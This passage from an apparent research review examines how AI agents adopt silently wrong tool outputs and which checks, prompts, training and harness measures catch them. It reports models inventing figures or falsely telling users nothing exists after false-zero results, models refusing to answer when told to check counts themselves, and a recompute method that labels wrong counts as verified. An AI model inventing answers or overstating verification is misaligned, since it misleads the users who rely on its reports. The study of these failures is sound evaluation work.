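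Commercial services have similar faults. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent malformed requests to services from 27 vendors. One people-search service found 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees when the range was written "51,200". With "51-200", it found 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. When the request used "vice_president" instead of the service's term, "vp", it found none.

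A false zero is the largest possible undercount, but zero is often a correct answer. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on tasks that led to false zeros. In the 94 runs that ended with no rows, the models tried a different search term 11 times and never recovered a real result. In 41% of these runs they told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. One model, for example, said that "5 to 7 million engineers" work at US companies.

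Some faults occur even when the tool returns a correct value. When the researchers asked for certified pre-owned cars, all 23 searches were for "used" cars, because the documentation listed only "used" and "new". The service returned 21 used cars, which matched the search but not the original request.

The form of the rule that a request broke best predicted whether it failed silently. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of documentation, 44 of 61 malformed requests failed silently. When it appeared in the *schema*, the machine-readable description of what a service accepts, all 111 produced an error. But a program that checks requests against the schema raised 110 of those errors before the requests reached the vendor, so the result shows the value of that program more than it shows that vendors report errors reliably.

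Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company that runs this checking layer, and they sampled only cheap, read-only services reached through it. Their survey of 2,501 public API descriptions doesn't depend on the company, and it found that only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that a program could check.

### Are plausible errors the most dangerous?

Since models usually adopt near misses more often than extreme errors, near misses look like the greater danger. Whether they are depends on three more factors. For any one kind of fault,

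$$\text{expected loss per call} = f \times a \times m \times c$$

where *f* is how often the fault occurs, *a* is the adoption rate, *m* is the chance that no later check catches the error, and *c* is its cost.

Suppose a code executor should return $1,000 as the amount of a payment, and a mistake costs the difference between the wrong amount and the right one. The smaller and larger code errors that Yang and colleagues planted changed the result by median factors of about 1.1 and 11, which here would give $1,100 and $11,000. If both errors are equally common and nothing else catches them, the expected losses per fault are:

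- small error: 35.5% × $100 = $35.50
- large error: 24.5% × $10,000 = $2,450

The large error does 69 times as much damage as the small one, although models adopt it less often. For the two to do equal damage, another check would have to catch 98.6% of the large errors and none of the small ones.

Half of the planted errors made the number smaller. For these, the gap in expected loss between small and large errors is narrower, because an underpayment can't exceed the whole amount. Dividing a $1,000 payment by 1.1 loses $91, and dividing it by 11 loses $909. The expected loss is $32 for the first error and about seven times that, $223, for the second.

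A flipped sign can also do more damage on average, even though models adopt it less often. Among the smaller errors, models adopted 56.3% of values with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong one. If the correct value is $1,000, a tool value of $1,100 is off by $100 and has an expected loss of $56, while −$1,100 is off by $2,100 and has an expected loss of $309.

Now suppose the payment system refuses anything over $5,000. The adoption rates below for $1,100 and $11,000 were measured. The rest are guesses from a straight line through those two points on a logarithmic scale.

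| Returned amount | Adoption rate | Loss with no limit | Loss with a $5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,010 | 36% | $4 | $4 |
| $1,100 | 35.5% | $36 | $36 |
| $1,600 | 34% | $200 | $200 |
| $4,900 | 28% | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| $11,000 | 24.5% | $2,450 | $0 |
| $1,000,000 | 3% | $30,000 | $0 |

With no limit, the largest error does the most damage even at an adoption rate of 3%. With the limit, mid-sized errors do the most damage, and the worst is the largest one the limit lets through. The limit has to be very reliable for this to hold. If it failed once in 100 payments, the million-dollar error would still have an expected loss of about $300, which is more than the expected loss from the $1,600 error.

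Small errors can do more total damage than large ones if they are common enough. In this example, a 10% error would do as much total damage as the $4,900 error if it were about 31 times as common. That is quite possible, since prices go out of date every day.

Whether larger errors do more harm also matters. If any wrong figure means redoing a report, all errors do equal harm once adopted, and near misses are worse only because models adopt them more often. Even then, they are only 1.4 times as harmful on average. So plausible errors are the most dangerous when harm doesn't depend on error size, when near misses are much more common than extreme errors, or when something else already stops the extreme errors.

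### Why laboratory rates are not field rates

Experiments mainly measure *a* in the formula. They plant an error in every return they study, so they don't measure *f*. If a tool had a silent fault in one call out of 1,000, an adoption rate of 35.5% would produce about four wrong answers in 10,000 calls. By the threshold test described earlier, a tool that reliable is nearly always worth consulting, so it makes sense to keep it and add a check.

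The API tests show which mistakes a service lets through, but not how often agents make them. Dip and colleagues put the wrong filter name into the documentation themselves. With the right documentation, the same models answered 92.1% of the questions correctly.

Models could also adopt wrong values more or less often in real use than in these tests. Yang and colleagues removed the true answer from every altered search result, but a real search will often return a page that contradicts the wrong one, which could reduce adoption. They also used public facts and one-step sums, while a company's agents mostly handle private data that a model could not have learned in training, which could increase it.

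The mix of errors also differs from that in real use. Half of the errors Yang and colleagues introduced were reversed signs, which real tools probably produce much less often. Models catch reversed signs best, so the 35.5% may be too low for faults in use.

### Checks outside the model

A range limit, such as the $5,000 cap, is the simplest check, but it misses every wrong value that falls within the range. Catching smaller errors requires an *invariant*, a rule that the right answer must satisfy exactly.

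Dip and colleagues use one for counts. The records that meet conditions A and B, plus those that meet A but not B, must add up to all the records that meet A:

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose a catalogue holds 120 tumour samples, of which 45 passed a quality check and 75 didn't. The correct counts satisfy the rule, since 45 + 75 = 120. If the API ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 for all three counts, and 120 + 120 is not 120. If every count is one too high, the first two add up to 46 + 76 = 122, but the API reports a total of 121, so the rule catches an error of a single record.

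A rule that parts must add up to a total can't catch an error that changes every count by the same factor. If the API doubled counts of 45, 75 and 120, they would become 90, 150 and 240, and the sum would still hold. For the same reason, the rule won't catch a mix-up between miles and kilometres. It can also raise false alarms. Some databases leave samples with no quality result out of both groups, so if five of the 120 samples have no result, the parts add up to 115.

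Two other checks target filters that the API ignores. One is to change the filter's value, for instance from human to mouse, and see whether the count changes. This caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters in the public APIs. The other is to compare the parameter names in a request with the API's published list before sending the request.

The second check requires few resources. On the nine databases, it cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because an agent that receives an error message can often fix its request. With the right documentation, the check left accuracy unchanged at 92.1%.

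But the parameter check covers only names. When the documentation gave the wrong format for iNaturalist's date filter, every answer was wrong with this check alone. Adding the test that changes the filter's value cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% were correct, and the agent gave no count in the rest.

Vendors can also prevent the mistake. One service in the test by Li and colleagues accepted 18 department names, but its documentation gave only one as an example. The models ran 88 searches, all with names the service didn't accept. When the researchers added the accepted names to the schema, none of 89 searches failed.

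The next table matches checks to faults. Apart from the missing filter, the entries are reasoning from how each check works, not measurements.

| Fault | What would catch it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated price | A date on the value, or a second current source | Range limits, sums, repeated calls |
| Neighbouring row | Comparing the row's label with the request | Range limits |
| Miles read as kilometres | A unit attached to the value | Most range limits, sums |
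| Thousandfold unit error | A range limit | Sums |
| Missing filter | The parameter check, a changed filter value, the count rule | Range limits, repeated calls |
| Flipped sign | A rule that the value must be positive | A limit on the size alone |
| Wrong entity of the right type | Comparing the returned name with the request | Range limits |

An outdated price is the hardest of these to catch because it is close to the true value, the API applies every filter correctly, and repeating the query returns the same price.

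### Asking the model to be careful

The model can also check tool results itself, and the easiest way to arrange this is to instruct it to. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models. The "compare" instruction was to weigh the tool's result against what the model already knew, "verify" was to investigate conflicts with further tool calls, and "disclose" was to report conflicts to the user. The table gives accuracy when the tool was right and how often the models adopted its value when it was wrong.

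| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

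The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy, but most of the problem remained. In code, adoption of wrong values fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. The instruction to compare helped more with search and sub-agents, but when the tool was right, models gave three to four fewer correct answers per 100, presumably because the instruction also made them doubt correct returns. The token-probability correction in *ClashEval* has the same kind of trade-off.

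The effect of the instruction to verify varied widely between models. It lowered the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano adopted wrong calculations by 29 percentage points, while Gemma-4-31B didn't improve. Running the same code again didn't help, because it gave the same wrong number. The planted fault multiplied every number that the executor printed, so an agent could have caught it by asking for 2 + 2.

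Labels on the search results also had modest effects, and the best one did about as much as the instruction to verify. A "low reliability" label, with an instruction to consider it, lowered adoption of wrong search answers from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high reliability" label, adoption was 74.9%. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X lowered it to between 71% and 72%. The researchers put these labels only on wrong results, so it is unknown how many correct results the labels would lead a model to reject. A real provider would also need a way to tell which results deserve the low label.

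Further training gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search tasks in four ways. In the most consistent method, the model was trained on pairs of replies, with a reward for the one that did not adopt the wrong value. This lowered adoption of wrong values by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen3-30B and by just over 1 point in the other two, with small losses of accuracy. Training on examples of successful searches raised adoption in GPT-OSS-20B by 12 points and lowered its accuracy when the returns were correct by 11.

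### Warning the model or withholding the value

Dip and colleagues compared instructions with stronger measures on their catalogue of 400 records. Their system, SilentGuard, is part of the *harness*, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. It applies the count rule after each filtered query, repeats the query once if the count fails, and removes the count if it fails again. It then rejects any final answer whose count hasn't passed.

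The table gives averages for seven open-weight models. The first three columns of figures cover runs with a planted fault, and the last covers runs without one.

| Measure | Wrong | Correct | No count given | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| General instruction to be cautious | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Model told to apply the count rule itself | 56.2% | 14.2% | 29.6% | 76.6% |
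| Warning when the rule fails | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning plus permission to give no count | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholding the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
| Recomputing the count another way | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% | 83.3% |

A warning alone had almost no effect on the agents' answers, even though the check behind it had found a real inconsistency. In a version of the test that used an earlier form of the check, agents reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs where they received a warning. The warnings did lower the models' stated confidence, from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43. The Qwen models' doubts about wrong calculations had similarly little effect on their answers.

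Permission to answer that the count "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, but only when combined with evidence of a failed check. The general instruction to be cautious included the same permission without that evidence, and wrong answers stayed at 73.3%. With both permission and evidence, wrong answers ranged from none in one model to 59% in another. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers.

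Except for recomputing the count, the measures that cut wrong answers did so mainly by producing fewer answers. With SilentGuard, correct answers on faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of that loss probably comes from one of the six planted faults, which affects only conditions containing "not". The tasks' own conditions don't seem to use "not", so the reported count was usually right. But the count rule does use "not", so it failed and SilentGuard withheld correct counts.

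Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −*λ*. Withholding loses 14.0 correct answers per 100 faulty runs and avoids 72.3 wrong ones, so it gives a better total if *λ* is more than 14.0/72.3, or about 0.2. In runs without a fault, accuracy was the same with and without SilentGuard, so the only drawback there is the extra queries, two for each condition in a request.

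Two of three newer commercial models also needed enforcement. With no protection, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna gave wrong counts in 59% to 89% of faulty runs, compared with at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. A warning with permission was enough for Sol, which gave wrong counts in 2.3% of faulty runs, but the rate was still 35.9% for Terra and 45.1% for Luna. The warning also lowered the models' average accuracy without a fault from 92.1% to 78.7%. Telling the models to apply the count rule themselves nearly eliminated wrong answers but cut accuracy without a fault to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

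The 1.7% figure applies to faults that the count rule can mostly detect. The researchers later wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. Every remaining wrong answer came from a fault that left the sums intact.

Recomputing the count gives the user a right answer 57.3% of the time, which looks like the best result in the table, but on the new faults it returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks. It marked 49 of those wrong counts as verified, which would give a user more reason to trust them than an ordinary wrong answer.
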